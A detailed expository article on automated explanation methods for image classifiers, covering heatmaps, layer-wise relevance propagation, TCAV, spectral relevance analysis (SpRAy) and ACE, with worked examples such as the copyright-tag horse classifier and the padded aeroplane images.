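# Automated explanation methods for neural networks: discovering, ranking and naming concepts, and testing the results

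## What a person did by hand, and which steps were automated

Automated explanation methods for neural networks are algorithms that search for recurring patterns in how a trained network reaches its answers and present people with a short list of them. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the current line of work began in 2019. Before then, people did most of the searching themselves, either by examining heatmaps one image at a time or by choosing in advance which patterns to test for.

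### Classifiers, activations and heatmaps

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra" or "cab". In a neural network, the photograph enters as a list of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each made of many units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. All the activations of one layer for one photograph form a vector, a point in that layer's activation space. In the later layers, photographs that look alike to people tend to be close together in this space, so its distances and directions are worth measuring. The network finally outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest score is its prediction.

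A reader can't learn from these numbers why the answer was "zebra". A heatmap (also "saliency map" or "relevance map") partly helps by scoring every pixel of one image for its contribution to one prediction. One of several methods covers part of the image and records how far the class score falls. Bau Lab's *Salience Maps* describes early maps of this kind, in which the answer "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. Another method uses gradients. In a keynote lecture, the computer scientist Been Kim (2021) explained it as imagining a small change to one pixel, seeing how much the prediction changes, and doing this for all pixels.

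Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works differently. It starts from the output score $f(x)$ and passes it backwards through the network. Every unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units $i$ that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

In this basic form of LRP, the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. An LRP map therefore shows how $f(x)$ is divided among the pixels, while a gradient map shows how sensitive $f(x)$ is to each pixel.

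A heatmap explains one prediction, whichever method produces it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) calls this a local explanation, and calls an explanation of a whole class, a set of examples or an entire model a global one. Averaging heatmaps does not reliably produce a global explanation. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ships. The wheelhouse matters most in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others, but the average of all the heatmaps highlights only the centre of the image.

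### Reading heatmaps one at a time

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) shows what a careful reader can learn from heatmaps. It compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local texture and shape of an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. Their average precision on horses was nearly the same, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model, but their heatmaps were very different. The network's heat lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's heat lay in the bottom-left corner of the picture, where the researchers looked closely and found a copyright tag. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely and the network's hardly changed. For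 the class "boat", the Fisher vector model relied mostly on the water below the boat.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. They also pasted one onto a photograph of a Ferrari, and the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The model's high test accuracy had hidden its reliance on the tags because the test pictures had them too. Such a model will probably fail on horse pictures without tags.

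The name for this behaviour comes from psychology. Clever Hans was a horse exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated him and described the work in *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907 and in English in 1911. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He was reacting to slight, unconscious movements of the people around him, who tensed as the taps approached the correct number. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs* recounts how animal researchers have since designed apparatus to minimise contact between experimenter and animal. In machine learning, the term "Clever Hans" refers to right answers that depend on a cue that merely happens to accompany the right answer in the data.

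Reading heatmaps also works on images other than photographs. In a network trained to play the Atari game Pinball, Lapuschkin and colleagues saw that the heatmaps did not highlight the flippers at all. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call the analysis of individual heatmaps by experts laborious and costly, and say it does not scale well. PASCAL VOC 2007 is small by current standards, but its 9,963 images are already more than anyone looks through exhaustively. When they read heatmaps from all 20 classes themselves, they missed a second fault, this one in the deep network, which became apparent only when an algorithm grouped the heatmaps.

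People can also misread a saliency map. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment in which they knew approximately what the right reading was. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then made training sets with different shares of the captions replaced by random words, including none. They trained four networks, one for each noise level, and tested them on pictures without captions. If accuracy held up, the network had been using the picture, and if accuracy fell, it had been using the caption.

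Fifty crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, one with no caption noise and one with complete caption noise. Each worker did six tasks on a single network, one for each combination of three classes and two heatmap methods. In each task, the worker saw four images with their heatmaps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale. The heatmaps correctly conveyed which of the two was more important only 52% of the time, when chance is 50%. In more than half of the conditions, the workers' importance ratings either did not differ significantly or favored the wrong one. Workers were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

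Later papers describe this result more strongly than it was reported. Ghorbani and colleagues write that people given identical explanations confidently found evidence for completely contradicting conclusions, but Kim and colleagues do not report how often workers disagreed about the same map. A rate of 52% could come from workers splitting over each map, or from maps that most workers read correctly in some conditions and wrongly in others. The second possibility must account for part of it, because whenever one heatmap method conveyed the right answer, the other did not. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, add that users almost always answered correctly when they had concept scores instead of heatmaps, but the original experiment did not show workers any concept scores. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that untrained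 readers could not tell from these heatmaps which of two cues mattered more, and that their confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Spotting one highlighted corner, as the horse researchers did, may well be easier than comparing two highlighted regions.

### Testing one concept at a time

The same paper proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) as an alternative to heatmaps. A person chooses a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV measures how much it matters to a class, such as zebras. This gives a global explanation, with one number for the whole class, and doesn't change the network.

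1. A person collects pictures that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random pictures.
2. The computer runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer $l$. Each picture becomes a point in activation space.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points, which amounts to finding the flat boundary that best divides them. The vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side and scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector $v$.
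4. For each zebra photograph $x$, with activations $f_l(x)$, it works out whether a tiny step $\epsilon$ in the direction of $v$ would raise the zebra score $h$. This is the directional derivative:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

5. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive.

If a layer has only two units, and for some photograph the gradient is (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so a push towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that photograph. If the product is positive for 40 of 50 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign, so it would be the same whether those 40 products were large or barely above zero. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes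 instead.

A linear classifier will produce a vector for any two sets of pictures, including two random ones, so a high score can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different batches of random pictures, and run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores. They keep the concept only if they can reject an average score of 0.5. For zebras, they dropped "dotted", which had scored high at one layer. Yeh and colleagues instead describe the test as a comparison with the scores of random concepts, whose "examples" are random images. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) makes the same comparison using a score that averages the magnitudes. The two baselines are the same only if random concepts score 0.5 on average, which isn't guaranteed for a given network and class.

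A direction that passes the test has a consistent relation to the class, but it may not represent what the person meant. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because many of the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits.

TCAV did well on the captioned pictures. For cabs, it scored the picture higher than the caption in all four networks, which matched their accuracy on images without captions. For cucumbers, the picture's score rose with the caption noise, as it should have. The researchers also tried TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For grade 1, the model gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like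 to tell the model to give this feature less weight for grade 1.

The drawback is that a person has to supply the concept. Collecting examples can be easy, and 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell". Yeh and colleagues point out that in other fields, labelling examples by hand may be too costly or impossible. The choice of examples also affects the explanation. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) examined TCAV and three other concept-based methods and repeatedly found that different example datasets led to different explanations of the same model.

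More fundamentally, the analyst learns only about the concepts she thought to test. Ghorbani and colleagues observe that there are unlimited possible concepts and that people may fail to choose the right ones. For example, an analyst studying the horse classifier could have tested manes, saddles and grass and gotten respectable scores for all three. TCAV could have confirmed that the copyright tag mattered, but only if the analyst already suspected it.

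### The steps, and who does them

Both manual procedures and the methods that replaced them have the same five steps. A person or a program collects evidence about the network, groups related pieces, ranks the groups by importance, names them, and checks the result. The researchers who studied the horses noticed that the hot corner kept recurring (grouping), judged that it mattered (ranking), recognised a copyright tag (naming) and cut it out to see what happened (checking). With TCAV, a person does the grouping and naming before the computer starts, by filling a folder with images of striped things, for example.

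Two papers from 2019 divided the work differently. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, which clusters the heatmaps of a class. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which cuts images into segments and clusters the segments.

| Step | Expert with heatmaps | TCAV | Lapuschkin and colleagues | Ghorbani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
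| Collect evidence | Algorithm computes heatmaps | Person gathers examples, algorithm records activations | Algorithm computes heatmaps | Algorithm cuts out segments and records activations |
| Group | Person | Person, by choosing examples | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| Rank | Person | Algorithm | Algorithm flags well-separated clusters, person judges them | Algorithm, with the TCAV score |
| Name | Person | Person, in advance | Person | Person |
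| Check | Person | Significance test, then person | Person | Person, with computed tests |

Lapuschkin and colleagues accurately call their method "semi-automated". Theclustering was automated, but people looked at the pictures in each cluster and wrote the descriptions, such as a source tag in portrait-oriented images. People then altered the images to see whether the horse classifier's answer changed. The paper's statement that the method summarises the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction" is true only of the clusters.

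ACE automates more of the work by using an algorithm to collect the examples that TCAV needs. Ghorbani and colleagues describe its first two stages as replacing a person, who could in principle go through all the images, cut out the meaningful pieces and sort them into groups. They present the method as working without human supervision, though people still choose the class, the layer and the clustering settings. They call the names in their figures a "subjective interpretation" of each cluster, and they recruited 30 people to test whether the clusters meant anything to others.

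## Grouping heatmaps to find a classifier's strategies

Lapuschkin and colleagues assume that a classifier may recognise a class in several ways, which they call strategies, and that images recognised by the same strategy have similar heatmaps. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) therefore clusters the heatmaps. Clustering the photographs themselves would group pictures with similar scenery, whether or not the classifier used the scenery.

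### From an output score to a grid of numbers

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output score and divides each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a tiny network has three pixels, two hidden units and an output score of 4, of which unit A contributed 3 and unit B contributed 1. Pixels 1 and 2 contributed 2 and 1 to unit A, so they receive 2 and 1 of its 3 points. Pixels 2 and 3 contributed 1 and 3 to unit B, so they receive 0.25 and 0.75 of its single point. The pixel scores are then 2, 1.25 and 0.75, which add up to 4. The total also stays the same from layer to layer in a large network, because every unit passes on exactly what it received.

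The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 5 and −4.9, the basic rule would pass back 50 and −49. LRP therefore includes several rules. The ε-rule makes the denominator slightly larger, which keeps these values smaller but loses a little relevance. The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions and weights them by α and β, which add up to 1. Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 for the deep network trained on PASCAL VOC. For the Fisher vector model, they used a "flat" rule at the last step, which spreads relevance evenly over all the pixels that a local texture measurement covers, so this model's heatmaps are coarser.

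Because pixel scores are additive, a region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. The researchers laid a 20 × 20 grid over each heatmap and summed the relevance in each cell, which turned every heatmap into a list of 400 numbers. Some step like this was necessary because the Fisher vector model accepts images of any size, so its heatmaps vary in size too. The shorter lists also made the clustering faster and, according to the researchers, more robust.

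### From heatmaps to groups

The next step builds a graph in which each heatmap is a point linked to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of images. The distance between two heatmaps is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding cells. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not. Lapuschkin and colleagues got highly similar results when they weighted the links by distance instead.

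To find the groups, SpRAy uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. $W$ holds the weights, and $D$ holds, on its diagonal, the sum of the weights at each point. For six heatmaps that form two separate triangles, with all links of weight 1, the Laplacian is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

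Now give every heatmap a number $x_i$. For any such choice,

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2,$$

so the result is small when linked heatmaps have similar numbers, and zero when their numbers are equal. An eigenvalue of $L$ is the value of this sum for certain special choices of $x$, the eigenvectors, scaled to length one. Giving the same number to all of one triangle and zero to the other makes the sum zero, and there are two independent ways of doing this, one per triangle. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zeros is the number of separate groups.

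Real heatmaps seldom separate so cleanly. If a single link of weight 0.1 joins the two triangles, the whole graph is connected and only one eigenvalue remains exactly zero. The second eigenvalue rises only to about 0.064, while the third is still 3. This jump is called the eigengap, and because it comes after the second eigenvalue, it indicates two groups. The second eigenvector shows which group each heatmap belongs to, since its entries are positive on one triangle and negative on the other. With more groups, a clustering algorithm such as k-means sorts the heatmaps by their entries in the first few eigenvectors.

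The eigengap shrinks as clusters overlap more. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with numbers drawn from four bell curves centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, four eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4, those four are no longer all zero, but the gap after the fourth is still clear. At 0.8, the curves overlap so much that the gap disappears. For the real heatmaps, the researchers used a normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, so that they could compare classes with different numbers of images. In the separate triangles example, this halves the eigenvalues.

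An optional last step, t-SNE, plots the heatmaps as dots on a plane, with similar ones close together. The plot is for visual inspection and is not used to find the groups. The 2019 paper gives no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over other techniques. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) suggests that the reason is that it also works when clusters are not convex. Because spectral clustering uses a graph, it can keep together a long, curved chain of similar heatmaps that k-means alone would split.

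### Horses and aeroplanes

For the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jump after the third and again after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe four strategies, but choosing four over three was partly a judgement. In one group of images, the heat lay on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. In the remaining two, it lay on the copyright tag, with portrait-format pictures in one group and landscape-format pictures in the other. These last two groups share a single cue, and they probably separated because fitting tall and wide pictures onto the same square grid puts the tag in different cells.

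When the researchers applied the same procedure to the photographs, or to the deep network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. Comparing the two models' accuracy would not have led them to the horses either, because average precision was nearly equal for that class. It differed far more for birds, at 45.90% for the Fisher vector model and 80.77% for the network.

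SpRAy found a group of heatmaps with heat on the tag, but the evidence that the answer depended on the tag came from cutting it out of horse pictures and pasting it onto the Ferrari. Lapuschkin and colleagues also measured the share of horses each model found in pictures with and without a given feature. The tag raised this share considerably for the Fisher vector model but hardly changed it for the network. Hurdles seemed to help both models, but the heatmaps showed that the network used the horse and the rider's knees and ignored the hurdle. Both models did better on horses with tall, narrow outlines, and a horse photographed from the front in mid-jump has such an outline. Comparing pictures with and without hurdles therefore could not show whether the hurdle or the outline helped.

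The second discovery came from the deep network's aeroplane heatmaps. Their eigenvalues had unusually large gaps between them, and one small cluster of heatmaps had its heat along the top and bottom borders. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had made photographs square by shrinking them and filling the empty margins with repeated edge pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue strips. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing the heat at the borders.

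They tested the suspicion by making the pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the image at its edge, cropping it, or filling the margins with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. All five lowered the average aeroplane score. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. In pictures of other things, margins of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger in the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, with margins at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait pictures, with margins at the sides.

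The network depended less on this cue than the Fisher vector model did on the tag, because most of its relevance for aeroplanes was on the aircraft. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network might mistake empty sky for an aeroplane when connected to a camera, but they did not test this. The episode is limited evidence that clustering is better than reading heatmaps, because it is a single case in which one team overlooked one cue. The researchers also nearly missed a cue when clustering. The Fisher vector model reacted strongly to plain background in the upper part of aeroplane pictures, especially the upper left. They noticed this in the t-SNE picture, but it was much less apparent from the eigenvalues.

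SpRAy contributed less to the Atari findings. The researchers had found the table-nudging in Pinball and a tunnel-digging strategy in Breakout mostly by reading heatmaps alongside the game. They then applied SpRAy to about 95 seconds of each game. The Breakout heatmaps fell into two or three groups that matched phases of play, such as the early game and the time after the ball had passed through the tunnel. The Pinball heatmaps fell into three groups, which also matched phases the researchers had already seen. The heatmaps still made the phases easier to find, because the screen images alone split into many small groups.

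### What decides which heatmaps count as similar

Euclidean distance compares each cell of one heatmap with the same cell of another. If two heatmaps are each zero except for a single cell with the value 1, the distance between them is 0 when those cells coincide and $\sqrt{2}$ when they don't, whether the cells are neighbours or in opposite corners. Heatmaps that highlight a watermark that is always in the bottom-left corner will therefore form a tight group, while those that highlight a logo that can appear anywhere may not form a group at all.

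One remedy is to align the heatmaps before clustering them. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies SpRAy to networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. The researchers warp each heatmap to a standard brain template, so that a given cell refers to about the same place in every patient. They also cluster the unwarped heatmaps. Alignment suits brains because they all have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement, whereas photographs of horses have no comparable template. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses SpRAy on the same kind of classifier to examine skull-stripping, a preparation step that removes everything but the brain from the scan.

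*Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (Anders, Marinč and colleagues, 2019) proposed a different measure of similarity for photographs. The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, treats one heatmap as a pile of earth and measures the work needed to reshape it into another, so a small shift adds little to the distance. The paper's version, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, compares only the distances between hot points within each heatmap. Three hot points therefore match any three that form the same triangle, even if the triangle has been moved, turned or mirrored.

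The researchers illustrated this with handwritten digits, where the distance ignored shifts and rotations. But it isn't better for every purpose. The horse tag was conspicuous because its position was fixed, and Anders and colleagues themselves consider Euclidean distance reasonable for watermarks and padding. An analyst who picks one of the two distances is already guessing what sort of cue the classifier may have learned, which reduces the advantage over testing chosen concepts.

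The resolution of the heatmaps had limited influence on the results. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained qualitatively the same results with grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 50 × 50. Anders and colleagues clustered heatmaps of 224 × 224 pixels without downsizing them and still found watermarks. A coarse grid reduces the effect of small shifts, but it could hide a cue close to the object because it merges whatever falls into the same cell. Both teams' best-known finds are cues at fixed places in the image, which are the easiest to find at any resolution.

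*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, presents SpRAy as a general recipe that works in principle with any heatmap method, including covering up parts of the image. The choice of method also affects the groups, because a clustering algorithm can only group what the heatmaps contain. When Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with gradient maps on Breakout, the gradient maps put no weight on the tunnel at any stage of training, so clusters of gradient maps would probably have missed that strategy. Colour information can also be lost, because researchers commonly add up the relevance of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. Anders and colleagues skipped this step when they looked for a colour cue. Deliberate manipulation of the heatmaps would also affect the groups.

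Whatever distance or heatmap is used, grouping cannot reveal a cue that the classifier uses in the same way for every image of a class. The eigengap indicates differences within the class, and a cue used in every image produces one large group, just as a sound strategy would. The average heatmap may be more informative in such a case. For the Fisher vector model's boat images, for example, the average heatmap was hottest along the bottom, where the water is.

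### Ranking a thousand classes

With 20 classes, a person can look at each set of eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues ordered the classes by their second eigenvalue, since a low value means that the graph almost splits into separate parts. For the Fisher vector model, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars. Anders and colleagues studied ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. They automated the ranking because inspecting every set of eigenvalues would be exhausting.

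Their score, $\tau$, measures how far apart the groups in a class are. For a given clustering, Fisher discriminant analysis looks for the direction $w$ that maximises

$$J(w) = \frac{w^\top S^{(b)} w}{w^\top S^{(w)} w},$$

where $S^{(b)}$ describes the scatter of the group centres around the overall centre and $S^{(w)}$ the scatter of the heatmaps around their own group's centre. The ratio is high when the groups are compact and distant from one another. Nobody knows the right number of groups in advance, so the researchers computed the score for every number from 2 to 30 and took the mean. A high $\tau$ marks the class for inspection.

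For VGG-16, a widely used image network, the class "laptop" had the highest score and "sliding door" the lowest. One laptop cluster consisted of computer-rendered laptops in the same pose, with only the lid pattern changing. Other high-ranking classes yielded a watermark on images of garbage trucks and, for "stole", a group of mannequins whose heads were highlighted in the heatmaps. The class "carton" contained two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right.

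In an expanded version of the work, published in a journal in 2022, Anders and colleagues checked the ranking by hand, judging whether each of the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones contained a suspicious cue. Within the top 20, a higher $\tau$ was a strong indicator of such a cue. Within the other two groups, the ordering was no better than chance. Some of the 20 lowest-scoring classes did contain a suspicious cue, so a low score does not rule one out.

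This check is weaker than it sounds. It measures whether $\tau$ orders the classes in each group correctly, but each group has only 20 classes, so a few changed verdicts could alter the result. The verdicts also rest on what the researchers call their "subjective human understanding" of the images. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) criticises an earlier "complex pipeline" that scales to ImageNet but covers only a few misleading features in a subset of 100 classes, a description that fits this work.

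An experiment with planted cues gave a firmer test, because the researchers knew which cues were there. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits. In each training set, they coloured about a fifth of the images of one digit and left the rest white. To see whether a network had learned the colour, they coloured all the validation images. Accuracy fell from 98 to 99% on white digits to below 30% on coloured ones for the networks whose coloured training digit was 0, 3, 6, 7 or 9. SpRAy separated the coloured images from the white ones for all five networks.

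It also did so for the digit 1, although colour affected that network comparatively little. It failed for the digit 8, where the network had a fairly strong tendency to mistake coloured digits for eights but the separability score was close to zero. SpRAy therefore missed a false cue that the network had picked up, even though the cue was bright, simple and present in a fifth of the class.

Looking for unusual activations, without using relevance, may not be enough to find a classifier's strategies. Anders and colleagues made two sets of training photographs with a small grey patch added to some of them. In one set, a quarter of the aeroplane pictures had the patch. In the other, a tenth of all pictures had it, and the researchers changed the labels of these to "airplane", as someone planting a backdoor would. An existing method that looks for outliers in the activations found the backdoor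 pictures perfectly, but it did barely better than guessing on the correctly labelled ones. The likely reason is that the network has to rely on the patch when nothing else in a relabelled picture points to "airplane", but can also use the aeroplane itself when there is one. This explains why Clever Hans cues are hard to find from activations. The researchers did not run SpRAy on the same pictures, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

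### Relevance inside the network

LRP passes through every layer on its way to the pixels, so it also produces a relevance score for each unit inside the network. Clustering these scores is another way to deal with the problem of position. A convolutional layer has $m$ channels, each a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image, and the scores for each channel form a small $h \times w$ map. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that one can cluster all $m \times h \times w$ scores, as Anders and colleagues did. Summing each map first would leave only $m$ numbers, which show how much each pattern mattered but not where it was.

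Anders and colleagues compared how heatmaps grouped at the input and at several internal layers of VGG-16. For laptops and mountain bikes, the groups were most distinct at the input. The cues there were the laptops' identical poses and, for the bikes, a grey border with a watermark. For swimming trunks, the groups were most distinct at the fourth layer, where the researchers divided the images into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much each contributed to the score. The first two clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not count as evidence for them.

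A list of relevant channels is harder to read than a heatmap. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), from 2023, turns the list back into heatmaps by sending relevance through only one channel or a chosen few. In the three-pixel example, the path through unit A alone gives the pixels 2, 1 and 0, and the path through unit B gives 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The two maps add up to the full LRP heatmap and show how much of each pixel's relevance came through each unit. A person can then try to work out what pattern a channel stands for by looking at its map alongside other images in which that channel was highly relevant. The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* accepts either LRP or CRP heatmaps as the input to SpRAy.

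Later methods summarise each cluster of internal relevance scores by a prototype, a typical pattern of channel scores for one way of recognising the class. They can then compare each new prediction with the prototypes as it comes in and flag it if it resembles none, whereas SpRAy examines a finished collection of predictions.

None of these methods can distinguish a fault from a legitimate specialised strategy. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* states that a person has to judge the outlying clusters, whether they come from heatmaps or from relevance inside the network. When an adhesive bandage appears throughout a cluster of medical images, a person can easily tell that it is not evidence of disease. The swimming trunks required more care, because anyone who examined only the two most distinct of the 32 clusters would have found nothing wrong.

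## Grouping image segments into concepts

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), a method by Ghorbani and colleagues, compares image segments regardless of their position in the picture, so it can group logos that appear in different places. Unlike clustering whole heatmaps, ACE can also pick out a cue that appears in nearly every picture of a class. Its drawback is that a segmentation program outlines every candidate concept without using the network being explained.

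### Three requirements for a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues considered "concept" hard to define precisely, so they listed three properties a concept should have. It should be meaningful, so that an example of it makes sense on its own and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel fails this requirement, but a patch of striped skin may meet it. A concept should also be coherent, which means that its examples look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Finally, it should be important, which they define as necessary for predicting the class correctly.

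The paper by Ghorbani and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The summary of its reviews praised the thorough evaluation but called their requirements "somewhat vague". Their illustration of importance is also questionable. They say that the pictured object is necessary for the prediction and the background colour is not, which is true of a network that works as intended. However, the aeroplane network that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined responded to plain, sky-coloured margins. ACE does not build in this assumption, because it scores background segments like any others.

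### From photographs to ranked concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, for each of 100 randomly chosen classes.

1. Take 50 random photographs of the class from the training set.
2. Divide each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The program for this, SLIC, groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
3. Enlarge each segment to the size of image that the network accepts, ignoring its proportions, and fill the area around it with a uniform grey.
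4. Run each segment through the network and record the activations at a late layer called "mixed_8".
5. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with K-means.
6. Keep the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster, and discard clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
7. Use the remaining segments of each cluster as the concept examples for TCAV, and rank the concepts by their TCAV scores.

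K-means starts with 25 provisional centres in activation space. It assigns every segment $s$, with activations $f(s)$, to the nearest centre, moves each centre $\mu_k$ to the average of its cluster $C_k$, and repeats both steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between segments and centres:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{25} \sum_{s \in C_k} \lVert f(s) - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Segmentation helps make the concepts meaningful, because a segment is more likely than a pixel to make sense on its own. The three resolutions are meant to capture textures, parts of objects and whole objects. Ghorbani and colleagues chose SLIC over neural networks that divide an image into meaningful regions because SLIC is fast and works at any resolution. They accepted that some segments would be meaningless or mix several things.

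ACE clusters the image segments and trims the clusters to make each concept coherent. Trimming should also remove meaningless segments. ACE enlarges all segments to the same size, so it put two car windows in the same cluster although one was twice as big as the other.

The TCAV score, used here for importance, measures whether a small push towards the concept tends to raise the class score. Checking whether the concept is necessary required a separate test.

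Step 6 keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter of the photographs and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, although the paper describes the trimming first. The rules are meant to keep asphalt, which is in almost every picture of a police van, and drop grass that appears in only one. But one photograph yields up to 145 segments, so a single picture full of grass could in principle supply the more than 100 segments needed to keep a cluster.

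ACE divides fifty photographs into up to 7,250 segments and keeps at most 1,000 after trimming. It therefore discards about 86% of the segments, or more if it drops whole clusters. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that ACE does not account for the information lost this way.

Ghorbani and colleagues chose most of the settings by trying alternatives. They compared several layers and judged "mixed_8" the best compromise, since earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects. They also compared clustering algorithms and got the best results with K-means, but gave no figures for this comparison. One of the other algorithms typically produced 30 to 70 clusters.

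Later users chose different settings. The example in *ACE*, the code that Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) released with the paper, uses another network, GoogleNet, and a layer called "mixed4c". *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive version of the method, also uses "mixed4c" and makes 10 clusters by default instead of 25. In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) found the number of clusters for their microscope images by trial and error. Two analysts can therefore use ACE on the same class and begin with different lists of concepts.

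The ranking can vary even when the clusters stay the same. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that TCAV results can change between runs depending on which random images are chosen. The ACE code's instructions recommend more than 20 sets of random images, and Sauter and colleagues used 100 runs.

### Whether people recognise the clusters

Ghorbani and colleagues tested coherency with an intruder task. Each of 30 participants saw six images at a time and had to pick the one that was conceptually different. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions on concepts discovered by ACE and 15 on concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. They were correct 99% of the time for the discovered concepts (14.9 of 15 on average) and 97% for the hand-labelled ones (14.6 of 15). Guessing would give about 17%. The clusters are therefore easy to recognise, but both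 scores are too close to the maximum to show that the clusters are better than hand-labelled concepts.

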